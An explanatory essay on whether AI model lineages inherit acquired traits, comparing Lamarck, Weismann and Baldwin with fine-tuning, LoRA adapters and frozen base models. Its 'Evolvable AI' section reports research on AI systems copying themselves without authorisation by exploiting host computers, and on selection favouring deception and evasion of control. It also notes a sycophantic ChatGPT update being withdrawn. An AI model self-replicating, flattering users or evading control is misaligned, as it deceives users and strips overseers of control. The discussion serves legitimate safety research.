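# Inheritance of acquired traits in AI model lineages, and whether they have a germline

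## Germline, soma and acquired traits, in organisms and in AI models

Inheritance of acquired traits means that an individual passes on to its descendants characteristics it gained during its life, through learning, use or injury. In most animals this happens only marginally, if at all. A weightlifter's children, for example, do not inherit the muscle their parent built by training. The usual explanation is that the germline, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, separates early from the soma, the rest of the body, and that changes to the soma are not passed to the germline.

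A developer can make a new AI model by further training one it already sells, and the new model then inherits by default whatever the old one picked up in training. Some people therefore describe AI lineages as Lamarckian, after Lamarck, the naturalist associated with the inheritance of acquired traits. Others reply that a developer can keep an early version of the model unchanged and return to it each time, and that this stored version is effectively a germline. Still others think "Lamarckian" is the wrong word for the process. Judging between these views requires some terms from machine learning and some definitions from biology, which are older and messier than the textbook contrast between Lamarck and Darwin.

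### Lamarck, Darwin and Weismann

The idea that acquired traits can be inherited was already folk wisdom in Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's day, according to *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?* (Koonin and Wolf, 2009). Lamarck added a chain of causes and a theory of evolution that rested on it.

Lamarck argued in *Zoological Philosophy* (1809, translated 2000) that surroundings change an animal's body only indirectly, through its habits. A lasting change in circumstances changes the animal's needs, which call for new actions, and these become habits if they go on long enough. The animal then uses some parts more and others less. Lamarck's law of use and disuse holds that an animal that is still developing strengthens and enlarges an organ by using it, in proportion to how long the use lasts, while constant disuse shrinks the organ and eventually eliminates it. His law of inheritance holds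 that offspring inherit these gains and losses when the conditions that caused them have long acted on the race, provided that both sexes, or at least the actual parents, share the change. He gave the example of a bird that flies badly when released after five or six years in a cage, though its parts have kept their shape. He thought the shape would change too if birds were caged for many generations.

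Later retellings tend to omit two features of this scheme. Koonin and Wolf stress that Lamarck and his followers meant only beneficial changes. The animal's own activity also has to produce these changes.

The laws do not explain how a strengthened organ could affect an egg or a sperm cell. Charles Darwin, who accepted use and disuse as a subsidiary cause of change, proposed a mechanism in 1868 that he called pangenesis. He supposed that cells all over the body shed minute granules, called gemmules, which circulate, multiply and collect in the reproductive cells. In the offspring, they grow into cells like the ones they came from. A cell altered by use would shed altered gemmules, and the child would inherit the alteration. Gemmules from before the change would persist alongside the new ones and might outnumber them for generations. Darwin used this to explain why such inheritance was slow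 and why long-lost ancestral characters sometimes return. His cousin Francis Galton transfused blood between varieties of rabbit and found no effect on their offspring, but Darwin objected that he had never said gemmules travel in the blood.

In the 1880s August Weismann, a zoologist at Freiburg, argued that germ cells collect no hereditary material from the body. In his account, a fertilised egg contains a hereditary substance, the germ-plasm. Most of it goes into building the new body, but a small part stays in reserve, unchanged, and forms the germ cells of the next generation. Heredity then runs from germ cell to germ cell, and each body is a side branch that ends. Biologists now use the term Weismann barrier for the rule that hereditary information flows from germline to soma and not back, and they recognise exceptions to it.

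Weismann's best illustration was the *Exercierknochen*, a bony growth that soldiers developed where the rifle pressed on them in drill. A father can pass on bone that reacts readily to pressure, but not the growth itself. His son has to drill to develop one, and it will not form any sooner because his father drilled. Weismann conceded that the body might influence the germ-plasm in a general way, for instance through nutrition, but he ruled out an influence that matched the acquired trait. If a bony growth somehow disturbed the germ-plasm, there would be no reason for the disturbance to favour bony growths.

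People remember Weismann for a cruder experiment. Defenders of Lamarckian inheritance had cited anecdotes about injuries, including one about tailless cats, shown at a scientific meeting in 1887, whose mother had supposedly lost her tail under a cartwheel. That October, Weismann cut the tails off seven female and five male white mice and bred from them. He did the same with some of their young, and continued for five generations. By January 1889, the mutilated parents had produced 901 offspring, none with a tail shorter than the 10.5 to 12 millimetres normal for a newborn mouse.

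This result countered the anecdotes but did not test Lamarck's idea, because the mice had not stopped using their tails, had developed no new need or habit, and did not benefit from losing their tails. Koonin and Wolf accept that the result badly damaged the public standing of Lamarck's idea, but they consider it technically irrelevant. A test of disuse would have had to leave the tails on and keep the mice from using them for a great many generations, while somehow preventing natural selection from producing the same effect.

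Weismann knew most of this. He wrote that five generations could not rule out an effect that needed a hundred, and that ruling out inherited mutilations did not settle the larger question. His main argument was theoretical. For a child to inherit a scar, the parent's injury would have to change the germ-plasm in exactly the way needed to produce a scar at the same spot, thousands of developmental steps later. Nobody could describe a mechanism that would do this or had observed anything that required one.

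### What makes inheritance Lamarckian

Koonin and Wolf interpret Lamarck's scheme in modern genetic terms as three conditions: an environmental factor causes a heritable change in the genome, the change affects a specific gene or genes, and it adapts the organism to the factor that caused it. In a Darwinian process, variants arise without regard to need, and the environment affects only which of them spread. Random drift, in which variants spread by luck, differs from both because nothing in it tends towards adaptation.

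Their clearest example of a process that meets all the conditions is CRISPR-Cas, an immune system in bacteria and other single-celled microbes. The cell inserts a fragment of an invading virus's DNA into its own genome, uses it to recognise and destroy that virus, and passes it on when it divides. A bacterium has no separate germline, so the new information has no barrier to cross.

Many writers use "Lamarckian" more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inheritance Systems* (2012, revised April 2026) applies "soft" or "Lamarckian" inheritance to the transmission of variation induced by the environment, and notes only that such variation may be adaptive. Suppose an AI model picks up a useless verbal tic in training and its successor has the tic too. This is Lamarckian inheritance by the loose definition but not by Koonin and Wolf's, because the tic isn't adaptive. The simplest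 approach is to use "Lamarckian inheritance" for the passing on of acquired traits in general, and to treat the three conditions as a stricter test that only some cases will pass.

A population can also look Lamarckian without inheriting acquired traits. In 1896 the psychologists James Mark Baldwin and Conwy Lloyd Morgan and the palaeontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn each proposed what biologists now call the Baldwin effect. In *A New Factor in Evolution*, Baldwin (1896) imagined creatures that hold objects with thumb and fingers on the same side. Under pressure, some learn to grip with the thumb opposite the fingers, and those that fail to learn it die. The survivors' young still have to learn the grip, but learning it keeps them alive, which gives ordinary selection time to accumulate any inborn variations that make the grip come more easily. The grip may eventually become an instinct.

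In the Baldwin effect, learning protects inborn variants that happen to favour the same behaviour, and so changes which inherited variants selection keeps. Baldwin described how this would look to an observer in *Organic Selection* (1897): "It will appear as if the modifications were directly inherited". The effect differs from Lamarckian inheritance because the learned behaviour itself never enters the germline.

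Baldwin also described a form of inheritance that bypasses biological reproduction. Young animals learn what their elders do by imitation and instruction, which *A New Factor in Evolution* calls "social heredity". Baldwin considered it heredity because it hands down abilities and influences which inborn variations survive. Lloyd Morgan preferred to call it "tradition".

### How a model acquires a trait

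A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn input text into output text. Training adjusts the weights in small steps so that the outputs score better on some measure. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer starts with random weights and trains the model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. This produces a base model, which continues a passage fluently but does not yet behave as an assistant.

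Fine-tuning is further training that starts from existing weights. Developers use it to turn a base model into an assistant, either by training the model to imitate example answers or by rewarding answers that score well with people, other models or automatic checks. Post-training is the collective name for the stages after pretraining.

A developer can save a copy of a model's weights, called a checkpoint, at any time. Checkpoints are exact and cheap to store, and they do not age. A developer can start again from a three-year-old checkpoint, whereas an animal breeder can do the equivalent only with frozen embryos.

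Fine-tuning can leave the original weights unchanged. The developer can freeze them and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, which changes the model's behaviour while attached and which the developer can later remove. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student need not receive any of the teacher's weights, so it can be smaller and quite different in design.

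A mouse's brain changes throughout its life, but a model's weights usually stop changing once a developer deploys it. If a user corrects the model, it will probably act on the correction for the rest of that conversation, because the conversation is part of its input, but its weights stay the same. Products that "remember" their users can do so by saving notes and feeding them back in as text, which also leaves the weights unchanged.

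A model can acquire traits in post-training, after the base model exists but before customers use it, or in deployment. Post-training traits are in the weights, so anyone who copies the weights copies them too. Traits from deployment exist at first only in logs, ratings and other records, and reach a successor only if somebody trains on those records. Counting both kinds as acquired seems more useful than counting only those from deployment, because it prejudges less, though one could object that post-training is more like growth in the womb than like life. Anyone who claims that AI models pass on what they learned "in life" should say which kind of learning they mean.

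### Four ways to make a successor

A hypothetical company sells accounting software and has fine-tuned its base model, Wren Base, into a support assistant, Wren 1. In post-training, Wren 1 acquired the good command of the software's menus that the company wanted, along with an unwanted habit of apologising before every answer. Since its release, customers have discovered that a certain tax form will not print until they close the preview window, and they have mentioned this to Wren 1 in hundreds of conversations. The fix is recorded in the conversation logs but not in the model's weights. The company now wants to build a Wren 2, and what the biological terms refer to depends on how it does so.

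| Way of making Wren 2 | Germline | Soma | Lifetime | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | Wren 1's released weights | The same weights, at work | From the start of Wren 1's fine-tuning until the company copies it | Each release |
| Re-derivation from the base | Wren Base | Wren 1, and later Wren 2 | One assistant's fine-tuning and service, up to its retirement | Each assistant made from the base; a new base starts a new line |
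| Fresh pretraining on data that includes earlier outputs | The collection of training text, if anything | Every trained model | From a model's first training to the last output that anyone collects | Each pretraining run |
| Updating from user interactions | The running weights | The same running weights | No natural end | Each saved checkpoint, by convention |

**Sequential fine-tuning** makes each new model by further training the previous released one. The company trains a copy of Wren 1, and the new model inherits both the command of the menus and the apologies, unless the new training happens to remove them. It does not inherit the printing fix, because that was never in the weights. The same weights serve as both germline and soma, so the nearest organism is a dividing bacterium rather than a mouse.

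**Re-derivation from the base** means starting each new assistant from the same stored base model. Wren Base gives rise to every assistant but does no customer support, while Wren 1 does that work and leaves no descendants. This is very close to Weismann's arrangement. Wren 1 is therefore an elder sibling of Wren 2, not its parent.

Wren 2 may still apologise. If the company reuses the example answers that trained Wren 1 to apologise, Wren 2 will acquire the habit afresh, much as the soldier's son gets his bony growth by drilling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes heredity, the reliable resemblance between parents and offspring, from inheritance, the causal process of transmission that accounts for it. Two siblings that both apologise resemble each other, but neither got the habit from the other. A customer comparing the two models could not tell whether the habit was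 learned afresh or copied in the weights, so somebody would have to look at the training records.

In **fresh pretraining on data that includes earlier models' outputs**, the company starts from random weights and trains on a new collection of text that includes some of Wren 1's answers. The new model inherits none of Wren 1's weights, but it might pick up the apologies if the text contains enough of them, and the printing fix if customers posted their conversations online. This is the data route, or inheritance through training data that an earlier model wrote or graded.

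The idea of a germline fits imperfectly here. Only the collection of text lasts from one generation to the next, and the working models write into it, which the Weismann barrier rules out. Darwin's gemmules, which the body sheds and the next generation receives, are a better match, as is Baldwin's social heredity. Parentage also becomes diffuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that where several systems of inheritance operate, an organism may stand in several parent-offspring relations at once. A model pretrained on web text could have a great many such parents, most of them unrecorded.

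Distillation is a more concentrated version of the data route, in which the training data comes from one known teacher. A developer can also combine it with re-derivation by fine-tuning the stored base on answers that Wren 1 wrote. Wren 2 would then inherit its weights from Wren Base but its habit of apologizing from Wren 1. Acquired traits can therefore pass to a successor through data even if no fine-tuned weights enter the germline.

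**Updating from user interactions** keeps the model in training while it works. Suppose the company trains Wren 1 every Sunday on the past week's conversations and customer ratings. The printing fix now gets into the weights because customers needed it, which is about as close as a language model comes to Lamarck's law of use and disuse. It is less clear whether this also passes Koonin and Wolf's stricter test. Training on ratings favors whatever customers like, which for some includes an apology, so the model would be adapting to its raters and may or may not be getting better at accounting support.

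Lifetimes are also hard to distinguish from generations. We could describe the March and April versions of Wren as the same individual at different ages, or as parent and child. The choice depends on little more than whether somebody saved the March checkpoint and gave it a number.

A developer can mix these methods, so a single company's models may have a germline in one respect and lack one in another. The disagreement over AI lineages is about whether the next model's starting point already includes anything the last model gained after pretraining. People who call the lineages Lamarckian say it does, because the next model starts from the last one's weights. Those who regard the frozen base as a germline say it doesn't, because developers go back to a copy that the last model's later training never changed. Those who object to the word "Lamarckian" doubt that either answer would show that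 the process is the kind Lamarck described.

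## The case that AI lineages inherit acquired traits directly

The prediction that artificial lineages would inherit acquired traits predates today's language models by decades. In their 1990 essay *Artificial Life*, published as a book chapter in 1991, Farmer and Belin expected a new class of organisms, first designed by humans but then able to reproduce and evolve, to emerge within fifty to a hundred years. They expected its evolution to have a "Lamarckian component" and to be extremely fast, because the organisms' reproduction would be at least partly under conscious control.

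The model for this was human culture, which Farmer and Belin considered essentially Lamarckian because people can teach or write down a lifetime's wisdom but cannot pass it on through their genes. In perhaps fifty thousand years, culture had taken people to the moon and given them the means to destroy life on Earth. Farmer and Belin attributed this speed to the direct inheritance of acquired characteristics and to innovation by conscious design instead of random guessing. Artificial life would extend both advantages from ideas to the organisms themselves.

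Direct transmission is different from design, though, as the essay's own example shows. In the stock illustration of Lamarck's theory, a giraffe stretches its neck and its calves have longer necks as a result. Farmer and Belin's giraffe instead realises that longer necks would be useful to its offspring and genetically engineers them. It never acquired a long neck itself, so strictly speaking it has no acquired trait to pass on. The accounting company would also be designing a trait if an engineer spotted the printing fault and wrote the fix into Wren 2's training examples without any help from Wren 1.

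One reason Farmer and Belin emphasised design was that random changes to the computer viruses of their day almost always broke them, so the viruses evolved mainly through the programmers who rewrote them. They expected artificial organisms to start out similarly, with humans modifying their genomes for commercial purposes, much as engineers revise the blueprints of cars. Later, the organisms would become intelligent enough to modify their own genomes.

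This forecast has been only partly right for language models. Weights are computer-readable and easy to change, as Farmer and Belin expected of artificial genomes, and a copy includes every change. But Farmer and Belin also assumed that designers would understand a genome well enough to anticipate the effects of changing it. Developers can alter any weight, but they can rarely tell from the weights alone how the model's behaviour will change, so they train the model and then test it.

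*Embodied artificial evolution* (2012), a paper about physical machines that reproduce, points out that an inherited controller may not suit an inherited body, so each new machine may have to learn to use its own body. In some such systems, experimenters can choose whether offspring inherit these learned skills, a choice animal breeders don't have.

### Evolvable AI

The most prominent recent version of the argument is *Evolvable AI*, which Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in April 2026. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels is an AI researcher, and Szathmáry is a theoretical biologist known for his work on major transitions in evolution, such as the origin of multicellular life. They define evolvable AI as systems "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian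 evolution". They think such systems may soon emerge from current trends.

In this argument for Lamarckian inheritance, "Darwinian" refers to selection, the process in which variants compete and the successful ones multiply. The variants need not arise by chance, so they can include acquired traits.

Evolution of this kind requires multiplication, heredity, variation and selection, but not genes or cells. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a summary of the paper, explains that success in AI could mean that developers reuse, fine-tune or deploy one version more than its rivals. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) concludes that current models already meet the conditions, since people can copy them, they vary, and some variants are more likely to be used further. Müller and colleagues require more before calling the process open-ended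 evolution. According to The Brighter Side of News, they consider two thresholds unresolved: humans still maintain AI systems, and deployment policies still limit how far the systems can evolve.

Müller and colleagues expect AI to evolve faster than organisms because it doesn't have to wait for useful mutations. The Brighter Side of News describes several shortcuts, including Lamarckian inheritance, which here means writing a learned improvement back into whatever the next version copies. Training Wren 2 on the logs that contain the printing fix would be an example. Developers can also pass on adapters, or merge models by combining their weights, so that one lineage acquires what another has learned. A language model might also identify a function it lacks and find suitable code in a public library. Müller and colleagues compare this borrowing to the way bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic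 resistance from other lineages.

A system can also store improvements outside its weights. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), a letter responding to the paper, lists prompts, memories, tools and code as other places to store them. It cites Continual Harness, in which an AI agent refines its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. If a developer gives these to a new agent, that agent inherits what its predecessor learned, even if nobody has retrained the underlying model.

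How dangerous this is depends on who controls reproduction. In what Müller and colleagues call breeder scenarios, humans set the criteria for success and decide which variants to copy, as farmers do with cattle. In ecosystem scenarios, variants compete in an open environment, and the best at spreading become common whether or not anybody wants them. Müller and colleagues argue that such competition reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

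Part of their evidence comes from Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray designed more than thirty years ago. Self-copying programs competed in it for memory and processor time, and Ray set them no goals. Some evolved into parasites that skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying and took what they needed from their neighbours. Hosts then evolved resistance, parasites of the parasites appeared, and cheats invaded groups of cooperators. Tierra is decent evidence that unsupervised selection can produce selfish behaviour, but it provides no evidence about inherited learning, because its programs varied by random mutation and learned nothing during their lives.

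Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may also make it better at deceiving people and evading control, whereas selecting cows for milk does not make them better at escaping from the farm, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that breeders will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and that behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures.

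They mainly recommend central human control over AI reproduction, which the press release says "needs to be absolute and complete". They reason that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They would require human approval before a system could deploy or host itself, and checks on the origins of adapters and merges. Rana and Singh would also have developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records covering prompts, memories, adapters, merges and reward models, and sign each variant so they could revoke it.

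Absolute control is a very demanding standard because anyone can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it and share the result without a central authority's approval. Müller and colleagues cite this decentralised copying as a reason to take the ecosystem scenario seriously, but it is also a reason to doubt that anyone could fully carry out their main recommendation.

### Facts and forecasts in the argument

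The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training changes a model's weights, and some AI agents also change their own prompts, notes and tools. This is a fact about software.
2. Whoever copies the changed files copies the acquired traits stored in them. This is also a fact about software.
3. Developers build new models from the changed files. This is a fact about some lineages, but it does not hold for a developer who returns to the stored base each time.
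4. A lineage that inherits learned improvements adapts much faster than one that relies on random variation. This is a forecast, based largely on the analogy with culture, although Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, have since derived a version of it for cases where learning is effective enough.
5. AI systems will gain enough influence over their own copying that humans no longer decide which variants multiply. This is a forecast.
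6. Selection will then favour variants that deceive people, take resources and evade control. This is a forecast too, with some support from biology and digital evolution.

The facts about software show that acquired traits can pass to a successor, which is all the basic Lamarckian claim needs, but not that those traits will be improvements. Copying preserves Wren 1's apologies as faithfully as its skill with the menus. Inheritance can speed up adaptation only if something, such as a developer's tests or competition between variants, separates the useful changes from the useless ones.

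The danger does not depend on Lamarckian inheritance, since selfish programs spread in Tierra without it. Inherited learning would speed up evolution, leaving people less time to notice a harmful lineage and stop it. Someone could therefore believe that AI lineages are thoroughly Lamarckian and that developers will stay in charge of them, or reject the word "Lamarckian" and still fear the ecosystem scenario. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that AI is still closer to domestication than to feral competition.

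The forecast that AI will influence its own copying now has some experimental support. The Brighter Side of News listed among the April paper's caveats that known agents could not fully replicate themselves. Müller and colleagues, in their July reply to Boudry, cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which models copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They acknowledge that this behaviour did not come from evolution. To make a lineage, the copies would also have to keep running, vary in ways that their own copies inherit, and differ in how well they spread.

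Müller and colleagues think regulators should not wait for those gaps to close. They appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle gives regulators a reason to act on an uncertain forecast, but it does not make the forecast more likely. Their reply also does not settle whether absolute control over copying would be cost-effective.

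### The same premise as a reason for reassurance

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that inheriting what earlier generations learned let humans leap ahead, but rejects the conclusion that AI might be about to do the same. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly expand across many fields while the techniques for keeping it aligned with human aims stop working. People who expect one often point to human history, in which humans evolved slowly for millions of years before civilisation took off in a tiny fraction of that time.

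Pope thinks the human leap happened because culture let people pass some of what they learned to the next generation. In most species, he argues, each generation learns a great deal, but that learning is lost when the generation dies, so only slow genetic change accumulates.

A simple calculation shows roughly how much learning was being wasted. If a brain updates twice a second over a twenty-year generation, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. This estimate assumes that an average brain update accumulates at least as much information as one generation of natural selection, but Pope's argument would hold even if the estimate were far off.

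AI developers put most of their computing power into a single large training run. They do not run billions of steps of learning in each of millions of small models, delete the models and then make one small adjustment to the design. In Pope's view, they therefore have no comparable gain to make by ending wasted learning. In this sense, he writes, developers have "already figured out and applied the sharp left turn".

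Pope concedes that developers "train each new AI from scratch" and reuse none of the computation that went into earlier models, so he is not claiming that AI models already inherit what their predecessors learned. He argues that even perfect reuse would not help very much, because each leading model takes several times more computation than the last. If the increase is tenfold each time, all the earlier models together used about a ninth as much computation as the newest one, so recovering all of it would add only 11 per cent. If computation merely doubled each time, perfect reuse would double the total, which is still far below a factor of 100,000.

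Pope allows for two other routes to very rapid progress. AI systems could contribute to AI research, or they could seek out new training data that gives them useful abilities. He considers the data route riskier, partly because training future models on the outputs of current ones could have unpredictable long-term effects. He expects both routes to produce a smaller relative jump than culture did, and to leave more room for experiments along the way.

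The main reply is that these exceptions undermine most of the argument. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that AI systems improving AI research are much like humans working out how to train other humans, and that AI systems seeking out data are much like humans preparing lessons for their children. Pope himself credits these mechanisms with the leap in human capabilities. If AI systems could do research at a human level, in many copies and at machine speed, Mowshowitz sees no reason why progress should not accelerate by orders of magnitude.

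This reply seems right about the mechanism. Pope's calculation shows that recycling old computation would yield little, but a better training method is worth more than the computation used to find it, and it can improve every later model. The reply does not establish how large the acceleration would be. Experiments take time and computing power however many researchers there are, and Pope expects AI systems to need new data from each field before they can master it.

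Pope's account of animals also leaves out Baldwin's "social heredity", through which some of what animals learned outlived them. If animals could pass on learning in this way long before civilisation, the ability to do so cannot fully explain the human leap. Something must also have greatly increased how much was passed on, or made it more valuable, and Pope's argument does not rule out a similar change in AI.

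Deployment, rather than training, may hold an untapped store of learning like the one Pope describes. Mowshowitz relays researcher Steven Byrnes's 2023 point that language models could not learn autonomously as humans do, but that future ones probably would. Wren 1 loses the printing fix at the end of every conversation in which a customer mentions it, much as a generation's learning dies with it in Pope's account. The gain from writing such learning back into the model would depend on how much of it is new, correct and useful to other customers, which estimates of computation reused from earlier training runs do not measure.

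## The case that a frozen base model already serves as a germline

When a developer starts every release from a stored base model, a release does not directly inherit changes made to the weights of the previous one. The case for a germline is that developers already do this routinely, with tools engineers adopted to save memory and money. On this view, AI development has unintentionally acquired something like a Weismann barrier.

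No well-known paper sets out this case in full, so a defender has to build it from engineering practice. A few papers use the vocabulary for related purposes. *Broadening Ontologization Design* (2025) applies Weismann's distinction to computer systems in general. It treats the data as the part that passes on and the schema, which organises the data, as the part that dies, though it calls this picture a simplification. *Machine Zygote* (2026) describes a simulated agent with a separate germline and soma, and specifies that the term germline "describes computational role, not biological composition".

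Role is a sensible test for language models too. A base model acts as a germline if later models come from it and nothing the working models learn gets back into it. Ordinary practice largely meets this test. Pretraining is expensive, so a developer has good reason to keep the result and reuse it. One base can produce many assistants, and if one turns out badly, the developer loses the cost of its post-training but still has the base.

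### How an adapter leaves the base unchanged

The separation is easiest to see in low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the most widely used kind of adapter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced it at Microsoft. Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Each matrix turns one list of numbers into another as text passes through the model. Full fine-tuning can change every number in every matrix. LoRA freezes the original matrix, W₀, and trains a correction to add to it:

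W = W₀ + BA

Suppose W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the developer chooses a rank of 16. B then has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying B by A produces a correction with the same shape as W₀, so the computer can add the two together. Each entry in the correction is the sum of 16 products, each of one number from B and one number from A. At rank 1, each entry would be a single product, so the correction could vary less.

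The savings are large:

| Part | Size | Numbers to train |
|---|---|---|
| W₀, under full fine-tuning | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| B | 4,096 × 16 | 65,536 |
| A | 16 × 4,096 | 65,536 |
| Adapter in total | | 131,072 |

The adapter has 1/128 as many numbers as the matrix it corrects, or about 0.8 per cent.

During training, the input x goes through both parts and the model adds the results, giving h = W₀x + BAx, usually with a constant that scales the correction. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly like the base. Training then adjusts A and B and leaves W₀ unchanged. Hu and colleagues suspected that the changes made by fine-tuning are simpler than the matrices they apply to, so a small correction would be enough. In GPT-3, whose matrices were up to 12,288 numbers wide, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough.

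The accounting company could use this method to make Wren 1. It would store Wren Base once and train a support adapter, which would hold both the model's knowledge of the menus and its habit of apologizing. Detaching the adapter would restore Wren Base's original weights. Attaching a different one could turn the same base into an assistant that drafts invoices, for example. Hu and colleagues calculated that storing a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 this way would take about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

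A developer can also merge an adapter by adding BA to W₀ and saving the sum as ordinary weights. Hu and colleagues consider this an advantage because a merged model runs as fast as the original, whereas a separate adapter adds some computation at every step. They note that subtracting BA recovers W₀, and the developer can then add a different correction.

That only works for someone who still has A and B. If the company keeps only the merged weights, it can't tell how much of any weight came from Wren Base and how much from Wren 1's training. If it then trains Wren 2 from the merged file, Wren 2 starts with the apologies, as it would under sequential fine-tuning. The company can serve the merged copy to customers without ending the separation, as long as it keeps the original and trains the next model from that.

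Freezing W₀ does not guarantee separation either. The company could leave Wren Base frozen but start Wren 2's training from Wren 1's adapter instead of a fresh one. Wren 2 would then inherit the apologies through the adapter, which would be part of the germline. The defender's case holds only if each model starts from a fresh adapter as well as a frozen base.

A developer can keep the base unchanged just as well without adapters, by copying it and fine-tuning every weight in the copy. Adapters mainly let a developer store many assistants in little space while keeping track of the base.

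### How much quality adapters give up

If adapters performed badly, developers would have less reason to use them and more reason to fine-tune whole models. Hu and colleagues found that adapters matched or outperformed full fine-tuning on the models of 2021, most of which were far smaller than today's. In recent comparisons, adapters perform as well as full fine-tuning or slightly worse, depending on how much the model has to learn.

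In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab tested adapters of ranks 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models. The adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of example answers when attached to every layer of the model. They fell behind when the data held more information than they could store. In reinforcement learning, where the model tries a task and receives a reward for success, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning.

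Schulman attributes this to how little information the reward carries. An attempt at a maths problem that is marked only right or wrong teaches the model roughly one bit. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, or about 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter for the eight-billion-weight model in question contains about three million numbers. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review of the field, also finds adapters surprisingly competitive in reinforcement learning.

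*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared adapters with full fine-tuning for training on example answers. Full fine-tuning did at least as well in all 72 matched comparisons, but adapters achieved a median of 98 per cent of its improvement while training between 3.1 and 12.6 per cent as many weights. *SRPO* (2026), which presents a method for training models to reason, found that adapters reached 97.8 per cent of full fine-tuning's accuracy on a mathematics competition. It also cites earlier work in which adapters lagged by 13 per cent after large-scale supervised training.

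LoRA and full fine-tuning can produce similar scores while changing the model in different ways. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave very different structures in the weights. In the reinforcement-learning runs that *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes, adapters moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning and left the input and output layers bit-for-bit identical to the base. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), another review, cites evidence that models with adapters stay closer to what they learned in pretraining, while fully fine-tuned models fit their new examples more closely.

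These results suggest that quality is not much of an obstacle for post-training that gives an assistant its manner or sharpens a skill. It becomes an obstacle when a developer wants to add a lot of new knowledge. Such large additions are also expensive to repeat, so they are probably the acquired traits a developer would most like the next model to start with.

### Apple's on-device models

Apple has used a shared base with removable adapters on a very large scale. Its technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), describes a language model of about three billion weights that runs on the user's device. Apple's features used adapters attached to this model, and in 2025 the company released a toolkit that let outside app developers train their own rank-32 adapters.

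According to the toolkit's instructions, Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, the original weights stay frozen and many apps share them. Each app adds its own adapter of about 160 megabytes. A cookery app could therefore train its adapter to write recipes in its house style without changing the base model that a banking app also uses, or what Apple uses to make the next base model.

Each adapter fits only one version of the base, because BA is a correction to one particular W₀ and there is no reason to expect it to suit another. Apple told developers to train a new adapter for every new version, and it changed the base at least once while the toolkit was still in testing. The cookery app's developer would keep the example prompts and answers and use them to teach each new adapter the house style again. Apple suggested 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and at least 5,000 for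 a complex one.

Apple has since withdrawn this option. In the Apple forum thread *Adapter Problem*, app developer alex_und3r asked why an adapter would not load, and an Apple engineer replied that the company no longer supports custom adapters as of OS 27, the 2026 generation of its operating systems. The rule about retraining for each new base therefore no longer applies to outside developers. According to Apple's *What's new in iOS 27*, apps can now swap models, tools and instructions during a session. Swapping them does not change the weights of Apple's model, so apps still have no way to alter the base. Apple still uses adapters itself for some editing features in its image model.

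The 2025 system has a serious weakness as an example of a germline, because Apple had already post-trained the model it called the base. That model was not the checkpoint that pretraining produces. Apple had trained it further on example answers and then by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which updated every weight. The shared model therefore contained traits acquired in general post-training, and the adapters contained only those specific to a feature or an app.

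Not all of Apple's adapters held acquired traits, either. Apple compressed its models heavily and used adapters to repair the damage. For the larger model on its servers, it moved the most important components of the weights into an adapter before compressing the rest. Removing that adapter would not restore the original base model, because the adapter contains part of it.

### What laboratories say about making a release

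Developers seldom describe how one release leads to the next, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) does so while explaining why the company withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in about a year, and it wrote that each one "involves new post-training". The company starts with a pretrained base model, fine-tunes it on example answers, and then uses reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources.

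On the most natural reading, the five updates are siblings, each derived separately from the base model. This is good evidence for the germline view because it comes from a leading laboratory and concerns a product with a vast number of users.

OpenAI describes its post-training in general terms and does not identify the checkpoint from which each update started, so its account does not establish that all five began from the same one. The company also tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one model, but it does not specify whether it combines the training recipes or the weights. Combining the weights of several siblings would be compatible with a germline, unless the previous release were also included.

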